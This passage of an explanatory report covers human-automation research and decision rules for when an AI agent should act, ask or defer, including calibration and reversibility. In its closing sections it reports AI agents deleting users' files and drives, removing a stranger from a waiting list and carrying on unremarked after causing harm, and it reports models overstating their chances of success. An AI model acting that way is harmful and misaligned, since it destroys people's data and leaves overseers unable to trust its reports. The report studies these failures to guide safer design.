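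The idea is still plausible. The icing experiment, in which wrong commands did more harm than wrong descriptions, is consistent with it, and so are the robotic arm results. If the boundary is real, a system that recommends an action has already crossed it, so leaving the final decision to a person would reduce the risk less than designers might expect.

### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

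Jamieson and Skraaning object that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about experts doing complex work. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. Of the other four, one tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, with air-traffic controllers, measured manual performance after a breakdown, and its tau was 0.

That zero is weak evidence against the hypothesis, though. The controllers tended to do worse with an unreliable aid than by hand, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the analysts scored it as a tie. Two of the other experiments without students were very small, one with six participants and the other with three per condition. Experiments this small often produce ties even when an effect exists.

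In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed their own data from two 2002 experiments with computers that guided people through nuclear plant procedures. In one, more automation made routine work more efficient and had no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. But most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone instead of in crews.

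*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) describes the other experiment, which was more realistic. Eight crews of licensed operators worked in a full-scale control room simulator, using the procedure system at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual. In each scenario, the crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief valves, and one of these stuck open. The crew was supposed to close a backup valve. Later disturbances, including an automatic reactor shutdown, brought the same fault back.

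More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the fault or change their workload. Their situation awareness scores rose, the opposite of what the lumberjack hypothesis predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex workplaces.

Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that this was not a proper test, mainly because the failure was a stuck valve in the plant, not a fault in the procedure system. A working procedure system might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. With only eight crews, it might have missed a real effect.

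Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues objected to this because an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They also thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' own opinions. As the hypothesis would suggest, the operators reported more trouble staying in the loop and cooperating with the system as automation increased.

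In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. To answer the point about sample size, they added data from two more scenarios, which gave them a 94% chance of detecting the kind of effect they sought. They still found no significant effect on response time or task performance. They have also defended their measure of awareness, noting that the 2014 meta-analysis itself accepted many indirect measures, such as whether operators followed wrong advice.

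The objection that the fault was in the plant and not in the automation is harder to dismiss. The nuclear experiment shows that expert crews can deal with a plant fault while using a highly automated procedure system, but not how well they would do if the system skipped a step or instructed them to open the wrong valve. Supporters of the hypothesis disagree about how much this matters, because many real accidents begin with a fault in something the automation depends on, such as a sensor, and not in the automation itself.

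The argument resumed in 2024 with *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, in which Skraaning and Jamieson use three aviation incidents to argue that researchers define failure too narrowly or too broadly. Fifteen commentaries followed. In one, Kanaan and Donmez classified the failures in driving experiments and found only two studies in which the fault came from automation and its supporting systems interacting badly. Several commentators agreed that experiments should include more realistic failures, but they did not settle whether the lumberjack effect occurs among experts.

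Accident records suggest that even experts can lose track of what automation is doing. By one count, crews were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness in 58% of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents. But such a list leaves out the flights on which a crew caught the problem, so it can't show how often automation leads to this loss or whether a higher degree of automation makes it more common.

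### Showing people what the automation is doing

Wickens believes that better displays can reduce the drop in human performance when automation fails, without giving up the benefits of automation. He describes an experiment in which 48 people with air-traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The aid worked perfectly for several sessions, then gave advice that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. Half of the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft's altitudes, which the normal radar view does not show well.

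The display improved routine performance a little and greatly reduced the damage from the first failure. Participants who had it also answered more questions about the traffic correctly. The display seems to have worked because it let people check the advice against the facts it was supposed to be based on.

The benefit of making automation more visible may not extend to systems that act. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that it helped people who were dealing with automatic control of individual components. Their third experiment did not reproduce the benefit for automation that carried out the steps of a procedure. Someone considering a recommendation has a natural moment to look at the display. If the machine goes ahead without asking, the person has to decide to look, and the step may be over by then.

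### Recent evidence from partly automated cars

Driving studies provide evidence from ordinary users doing a familiar task. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. The studies compared manual driving with SAE level 2, at which the driver still has to stay alert.

Unlike the 2014 analysts, Vasta and Biondi could estimate the size of the effects. They expressed each one as a *standardised mean change*, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. A value of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

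Drivers looked away from the road and other relevant areas more when the automation was on (an effect of 0.51). They looked more at the instrument panel, but also at other things off the road. They also did more unrelated tasks, such as using a phone (0.28). This increase was large in simulators (0.76), but that figure comes from only three groups of drivers. On real roads, the increase was 0.11 and not statistically significant.

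Mental workload hardly differed between manual and partly automated driving, with an effect size of 0.04. Supervising a car may be as demanding as driving it, but in a different way. Drivers rated manual driving as more demanding when they had to do another task at the same time, which suggests that automation frees some attention for other tasks. Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias in the results for workload and unrelated tasks, but not in the results for where drivers looked.

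These results support the lumberjack hypothesis's claim that people watch less when a machine does more. They don't test its prediction about failures, because the analysis did not cover how well drivers responded when the automation failed. The analysis also compared only one level of automation with manual driving, so it can't show whether attention keeps declining at higher levels. A driver who glances at a billboard on an empty motorway may be using spare attention sensibly, but the glance is dangerous if the car has just misread the lane markings.

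### Informing, proposing and acting

The case for automating information is fairly strong. The orange line and the status display both improved performance, and both did less harm when they were wrong than automation that chose an action. A designer who is unsure how reliable a system will be has good reason to start by having it show people what is going on. This still carries some risk, since pilots whose status display was wrong did worse than pilots who had none.

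It is harder to judge when a system should propose, because a proposal can do harm even though the person is free to reject it. The command display only made proposals, and its errors did the most damage. A recommendation can replace the thinking that would have revealed the mistake. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke make a similar argument about AI decision aids in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* They think designers often automate a person's analysis when they only mean to support it, which leaves the person as a passive supervisor. In the hospital, a system could show the doctor the fall in breathing and the drug record before it suggests a dose, or it could suggest a dose only after the doctor has entered one.

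There is less evidence on the step from proposing or asking to acting. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), people in a simulated aircraft responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left them to release the weapon than when the computer did everything. This favours keeping a person involved in the final step, at least when that person must stay ready to do other parts of the job. Endsley and Kiris's five arrangements are the closest match to proposing, asking, acting unless vetoed and acting alone, but they were tested in a single experiment.

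How much the fall matters depends on whether anybody has to take over. A pilot or driver may have seconds to do so, but a user whose assistant stops halfway through the Downloads folder can finish the job next week. The user's bigger risk is that the assistant deletes the wrong file and nobody notices. None of the 18 experiments tested an AI agent that takes hundreds of steps on a computer, so a designer who applies their results to such agents is extrapolating.

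Better routine performance can outweigh worse performance when the automation fails. Suppose a system that acts gets 95% of routine jobs right, and one that only proposes gets 90% right. When the automation fails, people using the acting system rescue 30% of jobs, and people using the proposing system rescue 70%. If every botched job does equal harm, the acting system does better overall as long as the automation fails in fewer than about 11% of jobs. If a botched job does 20 times as much harm after a failure as in routine work, that limit drops to about 0.6%.

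The 2014 meta-analysis can't provide these percentages because it uses ranks, which don't show how large the differences are. The nuclear experiment can't provide them either, because its procedure system never failed. A hospital would have to measure them by letting its own doctors use the pump in a simulator until they trust it, then making it fail without warning.

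## Calculating when to act, when to ask and when to do nothing

A designer who has such measurements, or reasonable guesses at them, can calculate which option does best on average. The standard calculation comes from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), a paper about software that shares control with its user and often has to guess what the user wants. Under Horvitz's rule, the software should act unasked only when acting has a higher expected value for the user than doing nothing.

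### The threshold for acting

Suppose a program can open the user's calendar after the user reads an email. The user either wants this or doesn't, and the program either does it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a *utility*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good it is. The utilities in this table are made up.

| | User wants the calendar | User does not want it |
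|---|---|---|
| Program opens it | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Program does nothing | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the calendar, the expected utilities are:

acting = 1.0p + 0.3(1 − p)

doing nothing = 0.6p + 0.9(1 − p)

On a graph with p along the bottom, each of these is a straight line. The lines cross at the *action threshold*, which Horvitz writes as p*. Setting the two expressions equal gives:

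p* = (0.9 − 0.3) ÷ [(0.9 − 0.3) + (1.0 − 0.6)] = 0.6

The program should open the calendar if p is above 0.6 and leave it closed if p is below 0.6.

The threshold changes with the circumstances. An unwanted calendar is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else. If this lowers its utility from 0.3 to 0, the threshold rises to 0.69. A user in a hurry loses more by opening the calendar by hand, so the threshold falls. It is also lower on a large screen, where an unwanted window covers less of the user's work.

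### Asking as a third option

Horvitz then adds the option of asking the user. Asking is usually a little worse than opening the calendar if the user wants it, but usually much better if they don't. Suppose asking has a utility of 0.9 when the user wants the calendar and 0.8 when they don't. The program should then do nothing when p is below 0.25, ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.83, and act when p is above 0.83. These two thresholds, where the line for asking crosses the lines for doing nothing and for acting, replace the single threshold of 0.6.

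Asking is worthwhile only if its line passes above the point where the other two cross. If questions annoyed the user so much that asking had a utility of 0.7 in both cases, either acting or doing nothing would be better at every probability.

Horvitz used the two thresholds in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. The classifier was initially trained on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that did not. Below the lower threshold, LookOut did nothing unless the user clicked an icon to start it. Between the thresholds, it asked whether the user wanted help. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud and listened for the answer. Above the upper threshold, LookOut opened the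 calendar and filled in an appointment.

Even when LookOut acted, it only proposed a calendar entry, which the user had to check and save. This kept the loss from a wrong guess small. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the most likely week instead of guessing the day. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

LookOut also waited before offering help, and it waited longer when a message was long, because people took more time with long messages before they were ready to turn to the calendar. Horvitz based the delay on data from several users but reported no figures for how often LookOut was right or how much time it saved.

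### The rule in minutes lost

The rule is easier to apply when written in terms of losses. Let L be the loss from taking an action the user doesn't want, M the loss from not taking one the user wants, and c the loss from asking a question. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. In the calendar example, L is 0.6, M is 0.4 and c is 0.1.

If the user's answer is always right, a system that asks will go on to do the right thing and lose only c. The expected losses are:

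- acting: (1 − p)L
- doing nothing: pM
- asking: c

If the system can't ask, it should act when p is above L/(L + M). If it can ask, asking is better than acting when p is below 1 − c/L, and better than doing nothing when p is above c/M.

Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to clear a batch of files from the Downloads folder. Answering a question takes the user half a minute (c = 0.5), and clearing the files by hand would take 5 minutes (M = 5). If the assistant wrongly moves the files to the Trash, the user needs 10 minutes to notice and restore them (L = 10). The assistant should then ask when p is between 0.10 and 0.95. If it would instead delete the files permanently, and the user would need about a working day to recreate them, L is 500 and the assistant should act without asking only when p is above 0.999. The lower threshold stays at 0.10, because if the user always answers correctly,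 the assistant never deletes the wrong files after asking.

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why one confidence threshold can't work for every action. An assistant that is 97% sure should move the files to the Trash without asking, but should ask before deleting them permanently.

The calculation is a simple case of the *value of information*, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. The value of an answer is the expected loss from the best decision without it, minus the expected loss from the best decision with it. A system should ask when this value is greater than the loss caused by asking.

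The same idea applies to questions of fact, such as which of two files a user means by "the old report". If the assistant estimates a 60% chance that it is the first file, and deleting the wrong one would waste 10 minutes, then guessing wastes 4 minutes on average. Asking the user is much better if it takes only half a minute.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to AI agents in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The approach matched or beat the best confidence thresholds tuned by hand for each task. Its advantage reached 1.36 points of utility in settings that penalized questions heavily.

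The rule also extends to more than three options. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats each option as a line on Horvitz's graph and picks the option whose line is highest at the current probability, p. Asking, assisting and acting need not come in that order as p rises.

Suppose the assistant can either move files to the Trash or delete them permanently, and using the Trash takes 0.2 minutes of the user's time even when the files are unwanted, because someone has to empty it. With the other numbers unchanged, the assistant should ask at probabilities from 0.10 to about 0.97, use the Trash from about 0.97 to about 0.9996, and delete permanently only above that. It now uses the Trash in most cases where it would have deleted files without asking, and in some where it would have asked.

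### When the person asked can miss an error

So far the user's answer has always been right. Now suppose that the person asked approves every wanted action but also approves a share m of the wrong ones. This share is the *miss rate*. The expected loss from asking becomes:

c + (1 − p)mL

Asking now beats acting only when p is below 1 − c/[(1 − m)L], and beats doing nothing only when p is above (c + mL)/(M + mL). There is a range of probabilities in which asking is best only if:

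c < (1 − m)LM/(L + M)

The right-hand side is the maximum value of this person's answer. An answer is most valuable when acting and doing nothing are equally good, in which case each has an expected loss of LM/(L + M). A perfect approver would prevent all of that loss, but one who misses a share m of the errors would prevent only a share 1 − m of it.

The table applies these formulas to the Downloads folder, again with c = 0.5 and M = 5.

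| Loss from a wrong action | Miss rate | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0 | Below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.95 | Above 0.95 |
| 10 minutes | 0.5 | Below 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.90 | Above 0.90 |
| 10 minutes | 0.9 | Below 0.67 | Never | Above 0.67 |
| 500 minutes | 0 | Below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.999 | Above 0.999 |
| 500 minutes | 0.5 | Below 0.982 | 0.982 to 0.998 | Above 0.998 |
| 500 minutes | 0.9 | Below 0.990 | Never | Above 0.990 |

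With a miss rate of 0.9, asking is never the best option. An answer is worth at most 0.33 minutes when L is 10 and 0.495 minutes when L is 500, but asking takes 0.5 minutes.

With a miss rate of 0.5 and a possible loss of 500 minutes, asking is best only when the assistant is between about 98.2% and 99.8% sure that the user wants the files deleted. Below that range, it should leave the files alone, even if the user would say yes. At 95%, for example, a "yes" raises the probability only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5), or 97.4%, because the user approves half of all wrong deletions. Deleting the files is better than keeping them only above 99.0%, so the approval isn't strong enough evidence to act on.

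Designers can do a lot of harm by assuming that users catch every error when asked for approval. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure about a permanent deletion and the user misses 90% of its errors. A designer who makes that assumption will calculate that asking has an expected loss of half a minute, and will have the assistant ask. The true expected loss from asking is 23 minutes, compared with 4.75 minutes for doing nothing.

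When little is at stake, the formulas also have the uncomfortable consequence that a user who checks poorly lowers the threshold for acting alone. With L at 10, the assistant should act alone above 0.95 if the user catches every error, but above 0.67 if the user misses 90% of them. The threshold falls because asking is no longer a useful alternative, even though acting is no safer than before.

*CAPTURE* (2026) analyses a similar problem, in which an agent can ask a question for a fixed penalty, but either a "yes" or a "no" may be wrong. If every error carries a penalty of 1 and the agent always obeys the answer, asking is worthwhile only when the agent's own chance of error exceeds the answer's error rate plus the penalty for asking. An agent can do better by combining the answer with what it already knows. For example, it could treat a "yes" to an improbable deletion as a reason to check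 again.

Doctors have long used the same mathematics, with treatment in place of action and a diagnostic test in place of a question. Pauker and Kassirer introduced the method, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews its use for tuberculosis. In one study it describes, clinicians' decisions about stable hospital patients with HIV implied that, if they had no test, they would treat for tuberculosis above a probability of 79.6%. If they had a rapid but imperfect test, the implied thresholds were 8.2% for testing and 97% for treating without testing.

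A person can also refuse an action they want, just as a test can miss the disease. If the person refuses a share f of wanted actions, the expected loss from asking rises by pfM, which further narrows the range for asking. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* gives the underlying principle that a test makes sense only if its result could change the decision.

### Related rules for people and machines

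The same reasoning can help to decide whether a person or a machine should do a job in the first place. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, compare the two at detecting failures. Their method needs each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. If q is that probability and one counts only losses, each candidate's expected loss per check is:

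q × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − q) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a hospital monitor misses 1% of cases of dangerously slow breathing and gives a false alarm on 5% of other checks. A nurse misses 20% and gives a false alarm on 1%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor is the better choice when breathing is dangerously slow in more than about 0.2% of checks. Below that rate, the harm from the monitor's extra false alarms outweighs the benefit of the extra cases it catches. This comparison covers only accuracy, not response speed.

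Often a machine raises an alarm and a person checks it. *Systems with Human Monitors* models this arrangement and finds that the best alarm threshold for the machine alone is not the best for the machine and person together. A hospital therefore can't choose the best threshold for a patient monitor without accounting for the nurse who checks its alarms. In the Downloads folder example, the thresholds likewise shift with the user's miss rate.

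In machine learning, the oldest rule of this kind is *Chow's rule*, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). It determines when a program that sorts things into categories should *reject* a case, meaning give no answer. Suppose there are two categories, and the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a rejection. The program should reject when the probability of the first category is between c and 1 − c. These are the thresholds c/M and 1 − c/L with L and M both equal to 1. If c is 0.5 or more, choosing the more probable category is always at least as good as rejecting.

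When c is 0.2, the program answers whenever one category has a probability above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96. The program only has to determine whether a probability is above the threshold, which is easier than estimating every probability exactly.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two reasons a program can have to reject a case. The case may be ambiguous, like a PDF that could be a receipt or an advertisement, or it may be new, like a file type that was absent from the training data. Chow's rule deals well with ambiguity, but it relies on the program's estimated probabilities, which may be wrong for new kinds of case. Designers often add a separate filter for these, which compares each case with the training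 data.

Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, but somebody still has to decide the rejected cases, and that person may be better at some than at others. *Learning to defer* takes this into account by training a program on past cases to recognize when to hand a decision to an expert, who may be a person or another model. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with first framing the problem. Designers can train the program and its deferral rule together, or keep an existing program and train only the rule.

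A program should defer to an expert when its expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the loss from consulting the expert, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). Suppose every error counts as a loss of 1 and a consultation as a loss of 0.03. If the program has a 10% chance of misreading a scan and a radiologist has a 6% chance, the program should defer, since 0.10 is more than 0.06 + 0.03. If the radiologist misreads that kind of scan 12% of the time, the program should decide for itself.

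This is more precise than using one miss rate for everything, but it requires paying experts to judge many cases during training to find out how often they are wrong on each kind. An AI agent also makes a sequence of decisions, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* warns that a threshold that works for one decision may not be the best for a whole task. Deferring is most useful before the agent commits to a course of action, because the side effects of earlier steps can limit what the expert can still correct.

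### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

All these rules depend on p. A system is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the actions it rates at 80% are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule, the classic reject rule, no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category instead.

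Overconfidence makes a system ask too rarely. Suppose the assistant estimates a 96% probability that the user wants some files moved to the Trash, but is right in only 70% of such cases. Its estimate is above the threshold of 0.95, so it acts, at an expected loss of 3 minutes instead of the half-minute that asking would take.

Recent studies of AI agents find overconfidence of about this size or larger. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to three leading models of the time, then had each model review the finished code and estimate the probability that it was correct.

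| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. Consulting several models helped little. When the models judged tasks before any attempt, in 87% of cases all three made the same prediction about whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

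Newer models have the same problem. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before starting. All were overconfident, by 13 to 41 percentage points, and the small models were less well calibrated than the large ones.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose unsolved geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 problems that remained after checks, its average estimate was 62%, and it solved 10%. Its estimates were less accurate, by a standard measure of squared error, than a constant estimate of 50% would have been. This is an extreme test, because the problems were open research questions and the model chose ones for which its estimates were high.

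A badly calibrated system may still be good at *ranking*, which means giving higher probabilities to the cases that go well. One measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 50%, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra scored 71%. It solved 4 of the 17 problems where it estimated at least a 75% chance of success, but only 5 of the other 70.

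Designers can correct estimates that are too high or too low by *recalibration*, which replaces each stated probability with the success rate in similar past cases. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple rescaling reduced the average gap between estimates and results to 1 percentage point. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking but must be recalibrated before it can be treated as a probability.

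But recalibration can't improve the ranking. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished code, it scored only 58% on the ranking measure. After rescaling, most of its estimates would be close to its overall success rate of 35%. With the Trash thresholds of 0.10 and 0.95, an assistant like this would ask nearly every time, so calculating the thresholds would have achieved little.

Calibration is harder to check when the stakes are high. The threshold for permanent deletion was 0.999. To confirm with 95% confidence that a system is wrong less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester needs about 3,000 cases in a row without an error. Few designers will have that much evidence for each kind of action.

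These studies also measure a slightly different probability from the p in Horvitz's rule. They measure whether a model would complete a task, while p is the probability that the user wants the action. An agent can correctly judge that its code works but be mistaken in thinking that anybody wanted the change.

### Asking without calibrated probabilities

One way round the problem is to use past cases to determine when a system asks. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this with KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. In the paper's example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

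KnowNo uses a statistical technique called *conformal prediction*:

1. The designers collect example situations, 400 in this case, and label the correct next step in each.
2. For each example, the language model proposes several possible steps and gives each a confidence score. The designers record how far the score of the correct step falls short of 1.
3. They choose a target success rate, such as 85%, and find a shortfall that at least 85% of the examples don't exceed. In the basic version with 400 examples, this is the 341st smallest.
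4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every step whose score falls short of 1 by no more than that amount.
5. If one step remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

If the 341st smallest shortfall is 0.9, for instance, the robot keeps every step with a score of at least 0.1. As long as new situations resemble the examples, the steps it keeps will include the correct one at least 85% of the time.

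This holds even if the model's confidence scores are poor, because worse scores leave more options on the list, so the robot asks more questions. In kitchen tasks, KnowNo's plans were right in 87% of trials, against 62% when the robot never asked. KnowNo asked in 67% of trials, while a simpler method with the same success rate asked in 81%. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the plans still met the 85% target, but KnowNo asked in 86% of cases.

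The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. If a robot asks in 67% of trials and the person chooses wrongly in a tenth of those, the success rate could fall by almost 7 percentage points. The guarantee also assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly and can carry out the step it chooses. Every error counts equally toward the target, whether the robot puts a metal bowl in the microwave or fetches the wrong drink. A designer who cares about the difference has to set a stricter target for dangerous tasks, which again requires estimating losses.

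Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) accounts for conformal prediction when training the language model, so that fewer options remain on the list. In its experiments, robots asked for help less often than with the comparison methods.

### Which losses count, and whose

The losses can be as uncertain as the probabilities. In a study by De Rooij and colleagues (2023), 242 health workers in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh said they would treat a patient for tuberculosis if the probability of the disease was at least 25%. The researchers also calculated the threshold from the harms of the disease and of the treatment, and got between 2% and 6%. By the formula L/(L + M), a threshold of 25% means that leaving a sick patient untreated is 3 times as bad as treating a healthy one, while a threshold of 2% means that it is 49 times as bad.

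The health workers may have been wrong, or the calculation may have left something out. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians feel more responsible for a death caused by needless treatment than for one caused by a disease they failed to treat. Someone setting thresholds for an AI agent can likewise ask people for a threshold or calculate one from the losses, and doing both at least shows when the two disagree.

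The burden a question places on the user isn't fixed either. Half a minute may be the right estimate for the first question of the day, but an interruption is more disruptive when the user is busy, and people may check less carefully as requests pile up. If they do, each question raises the miss rate for later ones, so its burden is more than the time it takes to answer.

Horvitz's rule also leaves out authority. An assistant can be sure of what its user wants and still not have permission to do it. A designer could include acting without permission in L, but would then have to give it a numerical value. Alternatively, the designer could require approval for certain actions, however likely it is that the user wants them, and use the thresholds only for the rest.

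Finally, Horvitz's rule uses only the user's utilities, but other people may bear the losses. Suppose the Downloads folder is shared, answering a question takes the user half a minute, and a wrong deletion loses the user 10 minutes and a colleague 490. An assistant that counts only its user's time will delete the files without asking when it is 97% sure, even though the expected loss to the two people is 15 minutes. Asking the user may not prevent this loss, because the user may not know which files the colleague needs.

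LookOut could let users set their own thresholds because an unwanted calendar bothered only the person who had set them. When a mistake would harm colleagues, patients or customers, the person annoyed by the questions shouldn't decide alone how often the system asks.

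## Judging how much is at stake and whether an action can be undone

In the Downloads folder example, a wrong deletion lost the user 10 minutes if the files went to the Trash and 500 if they did not. The assistant made the same mistake in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether the user can get the files back. Estimating the loss from a wrong action therefore requires judging both its *stakes*, meaning how much harm it does and to whom, and its *reversibility*, meaning whether somebody can undo it, how quickly and completely, and with how much effort or money.

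### Severity, numbers and who bears the loss

*Severity* is how bad the harm is for one person. It depends on both what the user asked for and what the system can reach, so a designer who considers only the files the user meant to delete will rate it far too low. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 publicly reported failures of chatbots and AI agents, and some of the worst began as cleanup tasks. One user asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and lost a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. Google's coding agent Antigravity was clearing stored files for a single project when it deleted an entire section of the user's drive.

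The *number of people affected* can grow quickly with software, because a program may repeat its mistake wherever people use it. Lovable, an agent that builds apps on request, wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. According to Wang and colleagues, more than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

*Who bears the loss* affects whose permission counts. In another incident, an agent trying out a booking system removed someone else from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. The agent's user would have lost nothing by approving that step, so asking the user would have been a weak safeguard, as with the colleague's files in the shared folder.

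Severity, the number of people affected and who bears the loss are safer to judge separately, with a bad result on any of them counting against letting the system act alone. Multiplying severity by the number of people can make very different harms look equal. One minute lost by each of 10,000 people comes to about 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, but few people would consider that nuisance as bad as one person losing a month's work.

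### Five parts of reversibility

An action can be reversible in some respects and not in others:

- *Existence.* Some actions have no undo at all. Antigravity's command bypassed the recycle bin, so there was nothing to restore.
- *Cost.* Restoring one file takes a click, but rebuilding a folder from an old backup may take a day.
- *Time limit.* Many undos expire. Roboflow, which provides software for training image-recognition models, keeps deleted projects in a trash folder for 30 days, according to Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*.
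- *Completeness.* An undo may bring back only part of what was lost. Deleting a Roboflow project also cancels any training in progress, and restoring the project may not recover those hours.
- *Noticing.* An undo is useless if nobody discovers the mistake before the time limit.

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI coding agents mishandling files. In 207 of them, the agent had done confirmed harm or somebody had demonstrated an attack. Where the report showed whether the user could recover, 31% of cases were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved some permanent loss.

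Most users noticed the harm immediately (83%), but 10% noticed only later and 8% remained unaware. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People are more likely to report disasters than slips they fixed in a minute, so permanent loss is probably rarer among all mishaps than these figures suggest. Unnoticed harm is probably more common than they suggest, because users can't report what they haven't noticed.

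These parts fit into the earlier calculations as a correction to the loss. Suppose a wrong action does harm L if nobody undoes it. The user notices a share n of errors in time, undoing one costs u, and the undo restores a share k of what was lost. The expected loss from a wrong action is then:

n[u + (1 − k)L] + (1 − n)L

The expected loss of 10 minutes for moving a file to the Trash by mistake applies only if the user notices every error and recovers every file. If the user overlooks 5% of the wrongly discarded files until the 30 days have passed, the expected loss rises to 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 500, or 34.5 minutes. If answering a question still takes half a minute, the assistant must be about 98.6% sure to act without asking, up from 95%, so an assistant that is 97% sure should ask before moving a file even to the Trash.

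### Why an irreversible step calls for extra caution

The general argument comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in work from the same year, studied choices such as whether to develop wild land that cannot be restored. They showed that if people can learn more by waiting, a simple comparison of expected values makes the irreversible choice look better than it is.

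OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains this with a forest and two periods. The owner can clear the forest for farming now, or keep it and decide again later. The owner knows what farming will earn but not what the forest will turn out to be worth, since it might contain valuable genetic material. With made-up numbers, the options are:

- *Clear it now.* Farming earns 60 in the first period and 100 in the second, a total of 160.
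- *Keep it for good.* The forest is worth 20 in the first period and either 240 or 20 in the second, with equal probability. The expected total is 20 + 130 = 150.
- *Wait.* The owner gets 20 in the first period and learns the forest's value. If it is 240, the owner keeps the forest, and if it is 20, the owner clears it and earns 100. The expected total is 20 + 0.5 × 240 + 0.5 × 100 = 190.

Waiting is better than either of the first two options, but somebody who compared only those two would clear the forest, because 160 is more than 150. The *quasi-option value* is the amount by which waiting beats the best immediate commitment, here 30.

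Waiting is valuable in this example because it lets the owner use information that will arrive later, even though the owner has no special dislike of risk. Clearing the forest removes that chance. If the owner could learn nothing more about the forest, waiting would be worth only 150, and clearing it now would be the best choice.

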